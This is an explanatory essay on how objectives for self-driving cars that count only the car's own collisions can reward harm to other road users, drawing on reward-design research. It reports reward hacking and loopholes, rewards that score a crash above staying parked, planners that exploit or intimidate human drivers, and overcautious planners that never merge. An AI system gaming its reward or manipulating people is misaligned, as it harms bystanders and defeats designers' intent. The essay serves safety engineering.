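# Can a self-driving car built to avoid collisions harm other people in doing so?

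## How a goal that leaves something out can harm people

The software in a self-driving car monitors the road, chooses a path and speed, and controls the steering and brakes. Developers build it around measurable goals, the most important of which is that the car should not collide with anything. This goal usually protects people nearby too, since the car cannot hit a cyclist without being in a collision itself. But sometimes the car can keep itself safe by doing something that puts other people at risk.

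A self-driving car on a motorway might swerve into the next lane to avoid a plank that has fallen from the lorry ahead. This is an *evasive manoeuvre*, which means braking, steering or accelerating to escape an imminent collision. If a driver already in that lane steers sharply out of the way and hits the barrier, the result is a *non-contact crash*, a crash among other road users that a car provokes without touching any of them. Developers who count only their own car's collisions would record the swerve as a success.

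### What the software optimises

An *objective* is the quantity that engineers build or train a system to maximise or minimise, and *optimisation* is the search for the behaviour that does this best. In a driving system, this search can happen in two places.

While the car is driving, its *planner* chooses its path and speed. A typical planner generates many candidate paths for the next few seconds, gives each a penalty, and picks the path with the lowest. The penalty is large for a path that ends in a collision and small for a jerky one.

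The other is in training. In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions, usually in simulation, and a *reward function* gives a number to each step of its behaviour. Training then adjusts the *policy*, the rule by which the system picks an action in each situation, towards whatever scored well. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that a policy's score is the total reward for a drive, averaged over all the drives the policy might produce. Training is meant to raise this score. A planner's cost is the same kind of quantity with the sign reversed, so leaving something out of the cost or the reward has similar consequences.

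*A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives a reward function with four terms. The car earns 1.5 points for each unit of distance it advances along its lane, a smaller bonus for travelling fast, and 10 points for reaching its destination. It loses 5 points if it collides. If hard braking would also have stopped the car in time in the plank example, swerving would still score higher, because braking would lose some progress and speed. Neither choice makes the car itself collide, and none of the four terms counts the other driver's crash.

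Safety rewards that penalize only collisions are common in research. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the simplest way to represent safety is a penalty if a collision occurs and zero otherwise, so a near miss gets the same score as passing at a safe distance.

Newer systems use more detailed feedback. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model from the chipmaker NVIDIA that is rewarded for the quality of its written reasoning, the agreement between that reasoning and its actions, and the quality of the path it drives. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the driverless taxi company Waymo pairs its driving software with a simulator for training and testing and a "Critic" that evaluates the driving. In Waymo's closed-loop simulation, the surrounding traffic reacts when the car swerves or brakes (Waymo, 2026). A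 simulator like that can show the neighbouring driver hitting the barrier. Whether the crash counts against the swerve depends on what the developers chose to score.

### Indifference to whatever the goal omits

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) makes the general argument with the example of a cleaning robot whose job is to move a box across a room. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, and a vase of water stands in its quickest path, the robot will probably knock the vase over.

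Amodei and colleagues explain that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment "implicitly expresses indifference" to the rest. This means that two outcomes that differ only in the state of the vase receive the same score. If one of them is also half a second faster, it scores higher. A person would find the half second trivial compared with the vase, but the robot's objective gives the vase zero weight, so any gain outweighs it. This is why they warn of major disruption for "even a tiny advantage".

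In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2021) describe an autonomous vehicle carefully designed and tested to yield to pedestrians and obey traffic rules. It does not slow down for puddles, so it soaks people walking nearby. If its objective is to minimize travel time, driving fast through the puddle is optimal. This can happen even if the car detects the pedestrians, because, they point out, a system can observe an effect of its actions without having any information that the effect is undesirable. They judge the splashing to be significant but unlikely to make a company withdraw its cars. The swerve around the plank is the same kind of problem, but it could kill someone.

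The computer scientist Stuart Russell observed informally in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when a goal leaves out some variables, an optimising system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, people want more of each of several attributes of the world, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The designer gives the robot a *proxy reward*, the score it optimises, which covers only some of the attributes. The *true reward*, the score that expresses what the designer wanted, covers all of them. They proved that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum.

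In the robot's final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy does cover, and get a higher score, so it would not yet have reached its final state.

The same thing happens when the car must pass through a narrow gap between the plank and another vehicle. Suppose the gap leaves two metres of spare width in total, and the car's score rises with distance from the plank and drops only on contact. Each extra centimetre of clearance from the plank leaves one less beside the other vehicle, so the best-scoring path runs as close to that vehicle as possible without touching it.

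The theorem assumes that the attributes compete and that optimisation runs to completion, but driving doesn't always meet these conditions. On a quiet road, a car can leave the next car plenty of room without giving anything up, and no driving system is a perfect optimiser. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also note that if an attribute left out of the goal falls to its minimum, that isn't necessarily a bad result. Their second theorem makes the damage depend on how low the minimum is, and for the safety of a person in the next lane it is very low. The argument therefore gives testers good reason to examine moments when other people's safety competes with the car's score, but it doesn't show how often such moments occur.

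A designer can add a missing item to the goal, such as a penalty for breaking the vase, but Amodei and colleagues argue that there are many kinds of "vase" and that nobody may be able to identify and penalise them all. Among the many things that matter in driving, Knox and colleagues mention progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, vehicle wear and the passengers' experience, as well as effects on people in other cars, pedestrians, cyclists and the climate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) includes impacts on surrounding traffic among the possible attributes, but advises designers to select only the necessary ones, because extra terms are harder to tune and can send conflicting signals.

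Some of the items are also hard to measure. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) observe that a designer can reasonably reward a car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but that it is difficult to reward the car for accommodating other drivers. They draw on a finding from the economics of employment that if a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers shift effort towards test preparation and away from what the tests miss. By analogy, a designer may have to weaken the reward for speed so that a vaguer reward for cooperative driving can have any effect.

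Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that leaving things out of a reward is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". That seems right about harms nobody has thought of. For those, researchers have proposed *impact measures*, which penalize a system for changing the world more than its task needs. But the conclusion is too pessimistic about the non-contact crash, because engineers can name that harm and detect it in a simulator where other traffic reacts to the car.

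### Four failures that are easy to confuse

When a driving system hurts someone, the right fix depends on what went wrong. Four different causes can look much the same to a bystander.

When a system pursues an objective, a *side effect* is a result that the objective leaves out. The splash from the puddle is a harmful one. It doesn't get the car to its destination sooner, and the car would have driven the same way past an empty pavement. Saisubramanian and colleagues use the term a little more widely, to include cases where the objective was sound but the system lacked some knowledge. For example, autonomous cars in Boston stopped for seagulls standing in the street because nobody had programmed them to edge forward and startle the birds.

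An *instrumental strategy* is something a system does because it helps reach the goal, although the goal does not ask for it. Many are harmless, like moving over early for an exit. But imagine a car that keeps drifting towards the next lane so that the driver there drops back, because an empty space alongside makes its own future collisions less likely. Here the effect on the other driver is the whole point of the manoeuvre. If the other driver ignored the drift, the car would gain nothing by it. (The theory of instrumental convergence concerns means that would serve almost any goal.)

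The swerve around the plank could belong to either category. If the next lane had room for both cars, the neighbour's crash was a side effect. If the car avoided contact only because the neighbour got out of the way, and the planner had predicted this, forcing the neighbour aside was part of the plan.

*Reward hacking*, also called specification gaming, means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing video game. It circled the targets that earned points and never finished the race. Similarly, a car rewarded for its speed at every moment could circle a roundabout indefinitely. Its passenger would never arrive, whereas in the puddle case the passenger arrives on time and a bystander is harmed. The boundary between the two problems is not sharp, because both stem from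 an objective that fails to capture what the designer meant, as Sodhani (2018) notes in *A Summary of Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

Finally, some harm comes from ordinary faults rather than from a goal that leaves something out. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. *Savvy* (2024) summarises the official findings: the sensors detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact, but the software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. It did not determine that the car needed to brake until 1.3 seconds before impact. Nothing in that sequence suggests that the software's objective rewarded hitting a pedestrian. By Amodei and colleagues' test, a wrong objective leads to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data, while better data or a better model would fix a fault of perception. Software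 that classified Herzberg correctly and braked sooner might have saved her, but better classification would not stop the car in the puddle example from splashing people, because its goal leaves that harm out.

It is not always clear whether a real incident resulted from an ordinary fault or from the goal the car was given. *Savvy* also lists a 2022 case in San Francisco in which a car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, turned left in front of an oncoming Toyota and braked hard in the junction. The US road-safety regulator reported that the software could predict another vehicle's path incorrectly, which would be an ordinary fault. Cruise described a decision between two risks, which would depend on the outcomes the system is designed to avoid.

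### Why people seldom consider such strategies

Sodhani remarks that people see sparing the vase as common sense. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield try to explain where that common sense comes from. Suppose a worker carries boxes under a contract that pays by the box and does not mention vases. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it, because law and custom add terms to the written contract. A worker who broke the vase might have to pay for it, lose the job or a good reputation, or feel ashamed. These terms also depend on the circumstances. If the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody will care about the vase.

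A chauffeur told not to scratch the car understands the instruction's unwritten limits and does not take it as permission to force another car into a barrier. Human drivers do cause non-contact crashes and splash pedestrians, but usually through panic or inattention. They seldom compare their options and choose one that leaves someone else to crash, whereas a self-driving car's planner compares options many times a second, using only the penalties its designers gave it.

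Engineers share the chauffeur's habits, so they are unlikely to think of penalising a manoeuvre they would never consider themselves. Training the car on recordings of human driving may teach it some of the same restraint, since people rarely make such manoeuvres on purpose. If the developers then train it further with reinforcement learning, and their reward function omits other people's crashes, the reward itself will not help preserve that restraint.

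## Listing the strategies that collision avoidance rewards

Engineers can avoid this blind spot by taking the goal literally. They list exactly which events count against the car, then look for the behaviour that would make those events rarest, even if no sensible driver would try it. The behaviour they find depends heavily on how they word the goal.

### Three ways to word the goal

"Avoid collisions" can mean that nothing should touch the car, that the car should never be at fault in a crash, or that its driving should not lead to a crash for anyone. All three require the same driving on most journeys, but they can require different manoeuvres in an emergency.

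Suppose an obstacle appears ahead on a busy motorway, and the car can brake hard, brake moderately or swerve into the next lane. The table gives the expected number of crashes of each kind. The figures are invented, and 0.04 means four crashes in every hundred such emergencies.

| Manoeuvre | Car hits the obstacle | Another vehicle hits the car from behind | Others crash without touching the car |
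|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Moderate braking | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Swerving | 0.01 | 0 | 0.20 |

If the goal is "no contact with my car", only the first two columns are added up. The car swerves because swerving has the lowest total, at 0.01, compared with 0.08 for moderate braking and 0.14 for hard braking. One swerve in five makes other people crash, but the total excludes the column for those crashes.

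The goal "no crash that is my fault" needs a rule for assigning blame. Suppose the rule forbids swerving and holds the following driver responsible for any rear-end crash. Then the only crashes left to count are the car's crashes into the obstacle. Hard braking scores 0.04 and moderate braking 0.06, so the car brakes hard. This protects the driver in the next lane, but the vehicle behind hits the car five times as often as under moderate braking.

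If the goal is "no crash for anyone", all three columns count. Moderate braking scores 0.09, hard braking 0.15 and swerving 0.21. Moderate braking is therefore the best strategy under this wording, but not under either of the other two.

Engineers have good reasons for including fault in the goal. Naumann, Lauer and Stiller (2018) point out in *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* that a car cannot guarantee safety through its own behaviour alone. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, gives the example of a car waiting at a traffic light, hemmed in by other vehicles, while a distracted lorry driver approaches from behind. Even perfect software could not avoid that crash. Naumann and colleagues therefore favour *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of mathematical rules published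 by the driver-assistance company Mobileye. The rules are meant to ensure only that a self-driving car never *causes* an accident. How much harm they allow depends on how carefully they define causing, and the blame rule in the example above is deliberately crude.

Counting everyone's crashes also has a problem, because a dented bumper counts as much as a death. Goodall suggests a simple objective that multiplies the severity of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results for each path. If hitting the obstacle were four times as bad as either of the other crashes, swerving would score 0.24 and each kind of braking 0.27. Swerving would then be the best choice, as it is under "no contact", but the car would choose it after counting the harm to the neighbours.

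### From the wording to a list

The table compares manoeuvres that are already known. To find others, an engineer can start from the definition of a collision, which is two things being in the same place at the same time. A car can avoid that by staying still, stopping short, moving aside, getting the other party to move, or making sure that nobody else is there. Each strategy requires more foresight than the one before.

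Foresight here partly means how far ahead the software plans. The guarantees that Naumann and colleagues describe cover the next one or two seconds, and many planners look no more than several seconds ahead. Foresight also means how well the software predicts people. *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of model. The simplest assumes that a person will carry on as before. A more complex one assumes that the person acts optimally for their own ends and ignores the robot. The most complex also includes how the robot's actions influence the person. The more complex models perform better but take more computing time, so a developer has a practical reason to use a simple one where it performs well enough.

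### Refusing to move, and stopping in a bad place

A car can avoid collisions by staying parked. To choose this, the software only has to predict that a car in its driveway is less likely to collide with something than a car in traffic. Current planning software can easily find this strategy, because staying put is usually among the options it compares. Goodall observes that a driverless car bound by a literal rule against harming people might never shift into gear, since entering traffic carries some risk. All three wordings reward staying parked, including "no crash for anyone". Developers add a reward for progress to counter this, and whether that works depends on how large the reward is relative to the penalty for crashing.

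Milder versions of these strategies appear in working planners. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, writes that cars usually treat people as obstacles to avoid, and that such cars may never manage to merge on a highway or may get stuck at a four-way stop. Naumann and colleagues explain that if the software assumes other drivers will keep to their paths whatever the car does, going second through a shared space appears to be the best plan. When two vehicles approach a narrow stretch of road and each waits for the other, neither moves. Naumann and colleagues also mention an earlier planner whose developers found that it was overcautious and sometimes drove like a learner.

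A car that stops for an obstacle needs to look a little further ahead, predicting perhaps a second or two in advance that it will hit something unless it brakes. Any present planner can do this, and stopping is usually right. But if the car stops just beyond a bend on a fast road, the drivers behind may have to brake hard, or may swerve into one another. Under "no contact", any resulting crash counts only if somebody hits the car, and under the crude blame rule it doesn't count at all.

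A planner can create a danger behind the car without predicting it. A lorry 200 metres back, travelling at 25 metres per second, takes eight seconds to reach a stopped car, so a planner that looks three seconds ahead would not predict the crash, which would be a side effect of stopping. A planner that looked further ahead might drive on to a safer place, but only if its score included what happens to the lorry and the vehicles around it.

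### Passing the risk to a neighbour

Swerving requires the planner to predict where the obstacle and the neighbouring vehicles will be over the next few seconds, which is also feasible. Goodall notes that at highway speeds, braking and swerving together are often more effective than braking alone, and that a car may also accelerate while swerving to avoid a collision.

*CommonRoad-Game* (2026) describes a simulator in which a person drives one car by keyboard against an automated one. In the tests, the person changed lanes suddenly, stopped in front of the automated car and deliberately blocked its way. One planner predicted that the person's car would keep its current speed and heading, and responded by changing lanes, which brought the two cars into closer interaction. There was no third driver whom the lane change could endanger, but a very simple prediction was enough to produce the manoeuvre.

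A planner that assumes the neighbour will keep a constant speed and heading protects them in one way, because it rejects any gap that they would have to open by braking. But it also cannot predict that a startled neighbour might steer into the barrier. The crashes in the table's third column would then be missing from the planner's forecast as well as from its score, and adding a penalty for them would change nothing until the forecast improved.

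### Making others give way

Better forecasts bring a new problem, because a planner that can predict how people will react can also use their reactions. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues gave the early demonstration in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016). Most planners at the time predicted where other drivers would go and kept out of their way. Their planner accounted for how its own movements would change what a driver did next.

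Sadigh (2017) sets out the method in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis. The researchers recorded people driving in a simulator and used inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that infers a reward function that would explain their behaviour. This gave them a model of what a driver is trying to achieve, which they used to predict the driver's best response to any sequence of actions the car might take. The planner chose the sequence that scored best for the car given the predicted response. The car carried out the first step, and the planner repeated the process.

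A little calculus shows how this leads to exploiting people's reactions. Write *a* for the car's planned actions, *h* for the driver's response to them, and *R* for the car's total reward. The planner improves its plan by working out how *R* changes as *a* changes:

d*R*/d*a* = ∂*R*/∂*a* + (∂*R*/∂*h*) × (d*h*/d*a*)

The first term is what the car gains directly from its own movement. The second is what it gains through the driver, which is how much the driver's behaviour affects the car's score multiplied by how much the car can change that behaviour. If the software assumes that the driver won't react to the car, d*h*/d*a* is zero and so is the second term. Once the software can estimate d*h*/d*a*, forcing a driver to move aside becomes another means of raising the score.

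Sadigh and colleagues report three kinds of behaviour. The car merged in front of a driver to slow them down or to reach its own goal faster. It straddled two lanes to make a driver move into a third. At a junction, it backed up slightly so that the other driver would go first. The planner found these manoeuvres, which nobody had programmed, by searching for a high score.

In some of these experiments, though, the researchers had written the effect on the driver into the car's reward. According to Sadigh's thesis, the ordinary reward covered fast driving without collisions. The researchers added a penalty that grew with the square of the human's speed to make the human slow down, and a reward for the human's position across the road to make the human change lanes. With the ordinary reward and the same starting position, the driver in the first experiment carried on undisturbed. These two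 results show that a planner can find ways to make people slow down or change lanes when its reward favours doing so, but not that the goal of avoiding collisions alone would lead to the same manoeuvres.

The merging results come closer to showing that. In a poster on the same work, Sadigh and colleagues report that a version of the car that treated the human driver as a moving obstacle planned conservatively and merged behind, while a version that predicted the driver would brake merged ahead.

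Ten licensed drivers then tried the system in a simple simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They drove more slowly when the planner was set to slow them down, moved to the side it was set to steer them toward, and went first at the junction more often when the self-driving car backed up. All three effects were statistically significant, although people didn't respond exactly as the model had predicted. Sadigh acknowledges that the planner dealt with only one human driver at a time, and that using it on a road would require more emphasis on safety and a longer planning horizon.

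*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) provides better evidence that designers don't have to program the effect deliberately. The cost function of its "selfish" car covered the car's own safety, speed, comfort and distance to its goal, with no term for slowing anyone down. In simulation, the car still merged into a small gap, making the human driver brake, and turned left across the path of an oncoming driver, who also had to brake. The car planned only one second ahead, in ten steps of a tenth of a second, so the strategy requires only that much foresight and a model of how people react.

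Sun and colleagues argue more generally that a selfish cost function does little harm in planners that merely predict people and keep clear of them, because those planners are conservative. As the predictions and the optimisation improve, they argue, the same kind of cost function makes the car too aggressive. When they added a penalty for inconveniencing the human driver, the car left a larger gap or waited its turn.

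A planner can also drive towards people to learn about them. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, describe a car that inches forward at a junction to find out whether it can go through. The planner gives some weight to actions that reveal the other person's driving style or attentiveness. If the other driver brakes, they have shown that they are paying attention. Not braking is also informative, but by then the car is closer to someone who may not have noticed it.

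### How far this kind of influence goes

Later researchers have tried to make the influence last. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues found that people soon learn to avoid or ignore a planner of the type Sadigh and colleagues built (*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, 2025). After the same car has cut in several times, a driver may speed up to stop it from merging. Sagheb and colleagues therefore designed a planner that also predicts how people will adapt from one meeting to the next.

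They tested a simplified version with a drone that repeatedly crossed the path of people walking through a room. The drone gained reward for moving forward quickly and lost 10 points for a collision. Its model of the person used the same trade-off, except that the person lost 100 points, so the modelled person had more reason than the drone to give way. The new version also earned a bonus for keeping people unsure of what it was optimising. It switched unpredictably between crossing aggressively and holding back. Over 25 meetings with each of 11 people, it spent significantly less time backing off than the older type of planner.

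In the driving study, 20 people met each of three automated cars 30 times on a simulated highway and 30 times at a junction. All three cars influenced the drivers at first. By the end, drivers had learned to resist the influence of the two cars that used the older method, but the new one still slowed them on the highway and crossed ahead of them at the junction. Drivers rated the new car as harder to predict and felt they had to change their own behaviour more. It also had fewer collisions at the junction than either of the others. So a car can impose on other drivers more effectively and still have fewer crashes, and a tester who looked only at collisions would rate it an improvement.

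Other recent studies aim at smoother cooperation. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) presents a planner that changes whether a human driver intends to go ahead or yield at a simulated intersection, and reports that it does so without compromising safety. In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026), Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues used driving-simulator data to model how people accelerate in response to an automated car. The drivers' responses differed significantly depending on whether the car yielded, refused to yield or adapted to them. Measurements like these could supply the term d*h*/d*a* that a planner needs to influence human drivers.

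Influencing other drivers is a normal part of driving, and a car that never did it would have trouble merging. In a virtual-reality experiment, *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that drivers had better experiences with a car that responded to them than with one that always yielded or one that never yielded. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of the approach that Sadigh and colleagues began, presents the approach as a way to steer drivers towards safer outcomes. The same planning method can also steer them towards more dangerous ones, depending on what the car's score includes.

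A useful test is to ask what would happen if the other driver didn't react. Naumann and colleagues also let their planner assume that others will cooperate, so it may choose to go first through a narrow stretch. But it checks whether the other driver is behaving as expected, and a second planner runs alongside it to make sure the car can still avoid causing a collision. Without such a fallback, everyone's safety depends on the car correctly predicting how the other driver will react.

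All three wordings can reward driving at people to make them move. "No contact" does so whenever the planner is confident that they will get out of the way. "No fault" does so if the blame rule always holds the following driver responsible, because a car could then cut in front of another driver, who would be blamed for any crash. Even "no crash for anyone" permits it as long as the planner predicts that everybody will brake in time, because it counts any crashes that result from frightening people but not the fright itself.

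A current planner can find this strategy if it has a model of how people react. If it predicts that they will carry on whatever the car does, it cannot plan to exploit their reactions. But a policy trained by reinforcement learning can find the strategy without an explicit model of people. If the simulated drivers brake whenever the car edges towards them, the policy can learn by trial and error to edge towards them.

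### Keeping other people off the road

The surest way to avoid hitting other people is to have none of them on the road. "No contact" rewards clearing the roads that the car uses. "No crash for anyone" rewards clearing all roads, since people who stay at home have no road crashes. "No crash for anyone" gave the best answer in the table but gives the worst one here. It counts crashes but ignores that people accept some risk of them in order to travel.

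To find this strategy, a system would have to predict, over days or years, what makes people decide to travel. It would also need some way of influencing those decisions, such as spreading alarming stories about road safety or persuading a council to close streets. Current planners predict only seconds ahead and can act only through the steering, throttle and brakes, so none of the paths they consider would keep anyone at home the next day.

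This limit normally holds during training too. In a typical simulation, each drive is short and the next begins with fresh traffic. If a policy drove so aggressively that real pedestrians would start avoiding the area, the simulator would still put just as many pedestrians into the next drive, so the policy would gain nothing from scaring them away. Developers could accidentally remove this protection, for instance by training a whole fleet on a score measured over several months in a city where people change their habits.

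The planner that Sagheb and colleagues built goes a small step in that direction, because it predicts how its behaviour now will change what a driver does at later meetings. But it can influence only how that person drives when the two cars meet. Intimidation could also backfire. Sagheb and colleagues warn that people may drive more aggressively if cars repeatedly merge in front of them. A much more capable system that could send messages, spend money and plan over years would be better able to keep people off the road, though researchers disagree about whether it would do so.

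## Checking the reward function before training

Once engineers have a list of harmful strategies, they can check on paper whether the reward function favours any of them. They write down two possible drives, add up the points each would earn, and see whether the better drive scores higher. Most of this needs neither a simulator nor a trained policy.

In 2021 Knox and colleagues turned the idea into eight checks and applied them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of these closely, mostly by writing to their authors to learn exactly how the rewards worked.

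| Check | The reward function fails if... | Failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | it rewards hints about how to drive, with no good argument that they are harmless | a flaw |
| Preference orderings | a drive that people agree is worse scores higher | a flaw |
| Indifference points | driving outscores staying parked even at a crash rate people would not accept | a flaw |
| Learnable loopholes | it encourages bad behaviour seen in a trained policy | a flaw |
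| Missing attributes | an outcome that matters has no term | a warning |
| Redundant attributes | two terms measure the same outcome | a warning |
| Trial-and-error design | its designers adjusted it until a trained policy behaved well | a warning |
| Incomplete description | the publication omits details, such as when a drive ends | a warning |

### Points for hints

Textbooks on AI advise designers to reward the outcomes they want and leave the method to the learning system. Designers often add hints anyway, a practice called *reward shaping*, because a car rewarded only on arrival gets little feedback while it learns. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 publications clearly did this and two more arguably did. The hints included staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight, overtaking, and not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes is usually harmless, but it discourages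 the car from moving over to give more room to a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

Some forms of reward shaping are proven to leave the best policy unchanged. Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping, but none discussed such a guarantee or identified which reward terms were hints and which were the real goal.

Hints can also reward driving that puts other people at risk. A reward function that Min, Kim and Huh published in 2019 gave 0.5 points for each overtake and took away 0.25 for a lane change and 10 for a collision. Forty overtakes with one lane change each therefore offset the penalty for a collision, and the car earns the same points whether or not the driver it overtakes has to brake. Comfort terms can have a similar effect. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* found two publications that penalised hard braking, and it warned that this penalty could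 conflict with safety. In the example of the plank on the motorway, such a penalty lowers the score for braking relative to swerving.

Researchers still use hints in the reward, such as points for speed and a penalty for straying from the lane centre. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses both, alongside terms for progress, crashing, leaving the road and finishing the route.

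### Comparing two drives

People find it hard to give a drive a consistent score, but they can often say at once which of two drives is better. Knox and colleagues chose a pair that leaves no room for argument. In one drive the car goes along normally and crashes halfway to its destination. In the other it stays parked. They could estimate both scores for nine of the ten reward functions, and in seven of the nine the crash scored higher. (One of the nine was written for a racing video game, which they say real-world safety standards should not be used to judge.)

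In the reward function published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, the car earns one point for each metre of progress. It loses 2 points if it ends up entirely in the other lane, but only 0.00002 points if the collision damage is total. On a one-kilometre trip, a drive that crashes halfway scores about 501 points, while a car that stays parked scores zero.

Penalties for delay can strengthen the incentive to crash. Another of the seven reward functions deducted 50 points for a crash, 50 for running out of time, and further points for every second the car spent below its desired speed. Knox and colleagues estimated that a car that stayed parked would score about −3,711, while one that crashed halfway would score 175. For the same reason, a car stuck behind an obstacle can score better by driving into it than by waiting.

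Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues followed their 2024 review with *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), which tried to fix this problem. They removed the penalty for running out of time, ranked the car's goals by priority, and penalised collisions more heavily at higher speed. They also penalised the car for getting too close to others, using distances adapted from Mobileye's RSS rules. In simulated intersections without traffic lights, their reward led to 21% fewer collisions on average than the rewards they compared it with. But its safety terms cover only the car's own collisions and its distance from others, so the car would still receive no penalty for a crash between two other vehicles.

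Some newer reward functions avoid long lists of terms. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* describes one called CaRL, which mainly rewards completing the route and, after an infraction, either ends the drive or multiplies the reward by a factor below one. A design like this needs the same comparison, because a car that crashes halfway keeps its reward for the first half unless the crash penalty is at least as large.

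Engineers can also use the method to test for harm to other people. In the plank example, they would compare braking in time with the swerve that makes a neighbour hit the barrier. If the swerve scores higher, they know before training that the reward function is wrong. None of the reward functions described so far in this section has a term for the neighbour's crash.

### How many crashes the score allows

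A reward function can rank a parked car above a certain crash and still encourage reckless driving, because real trips carry only some chance of a crash. The next check finds the chance at which setting out and staying parked score the same on average. Write *p* for the probability that a trip succeeds, and *G* for the total score of a drive. The *indifference point* is the value of *p* that solves

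*G*(parked) = *p* × *G*(success) + (1 − *p*) × *G*(crash)

Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre, its trips are 10 km long, and a crash costs 10 points. A successful trip scores 10. A trip that ends in a crash halfway scores 5 − 10 = −5, and staying parked scores 0. The equation becomes

0 = 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*)

so *p* = 1/3. At that point the car completes one trip for every two that end in a crash. It drives 10 km on the successful trip and 5 km on each of the others, which makes 20 km for two crashes, or one crash every 10 km. If the car crashes any less often than that, driving scores better than staying at home.

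The car in the example earns one point per kilometre, so it breaks even when the number of kilometres it drives per crash equals the penalty in points. If the designers want the car to stay parked unless it can drive a million kilometres per crash, the penalty has to be a million points. A penalty of 10 or 100 points allows a crash rate that no one would tolerate, even though it may look severe next to a reward of 1.

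For the seven reward functions that failed the previous check, no crash rate is high enough to make parking the better choice, since even a certain crash scores higher. For the other two, Knox and colleagues calculated the crash rate at which driving and parking score equally. This was one crash every 0.11 km for a function designed for crossing a junction, and one every 1.02 km for the strictest function, from a 2019 system called LeTS-Drive. Even under the strictest function, driving would still score higher than parking at about 2,000 times the crash rate they estimated for legally drunk 16- and 17-year-old Americans.

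These figures are rough because Knox and colleagues had to assume the length of some trips, and their human crash rates count only collisions reported to the police. The two strictest reward functions also came from short drives of about 20 and 40 metres, which lowers the number of kilometres per crash. But the strictest one still tolerates too many crashes when measured by trips instead of kilometres, since it breaks even at about one crash in every 26 trips.

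### When a heavy penalty keeps the car parked

A very large crash penalty can stop a policy from learning to drive. Early in training, a policy drives badly and might crash every 50 km. With a penalty of a million points per crash, it would lose an average of 20,000 points per kilometre, so it would score best by never moving. Once it learned to stay parked, it would get no practice and never improve. Abouelazm and colleagues gave progress a fairly high priority because ranking it too low risks a similar result, a policy that always stays still.

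Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen and propose two remedies. Developers can begin with a policy that already drives reasonably well. They can also start with a small crash penalty and raise it as the policy improves. In the example above, a policy that crashes every 50 km still gains from driving if the penalty is 10, and by the time it crashes every 5,000 km the penalty can be 1,000. The designers first write down the true reward, with the full penalty, and use the smaller penalties only as a temporary training aid, so the car is learning from the true reward by the end of training.

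This answers the objection in principle, but Knox and colleagues did not know whether it would work in practice and listed an experimental demonstration as future work. For the reply to hold, developers must also continue training past the penalty's lenient early values.

### Loopholes

A *loophole* is a flaw in a reward that allows reward hacking, like the one that would keep a car circling a roundabout. People usually find one after a trained policy does something odd, so this check can't be finished before training. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a drive that contains the bad behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and comparing the scores of the two drives, which can still be worked out on paper. If the worse drive scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole.

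"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" reports no catastrophic loopholes in the reward functions used in driving research. Its one example is mild and comes from a racing game, where cars trained by Jaritz and colleagues did not take the best route round the track, partly because their reward encouraged them to stay in the middle.

Knox and colleagues suspect that designers had already removed the worst loopholes by trial and error. For eight papers, researchers described how they had designed the reward. In all eight cases, they had trained a policy, looked at how it drove, and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. Knox and colleagues consider this a warning sign because a reward tuned in one setting may have unknown effects in another.

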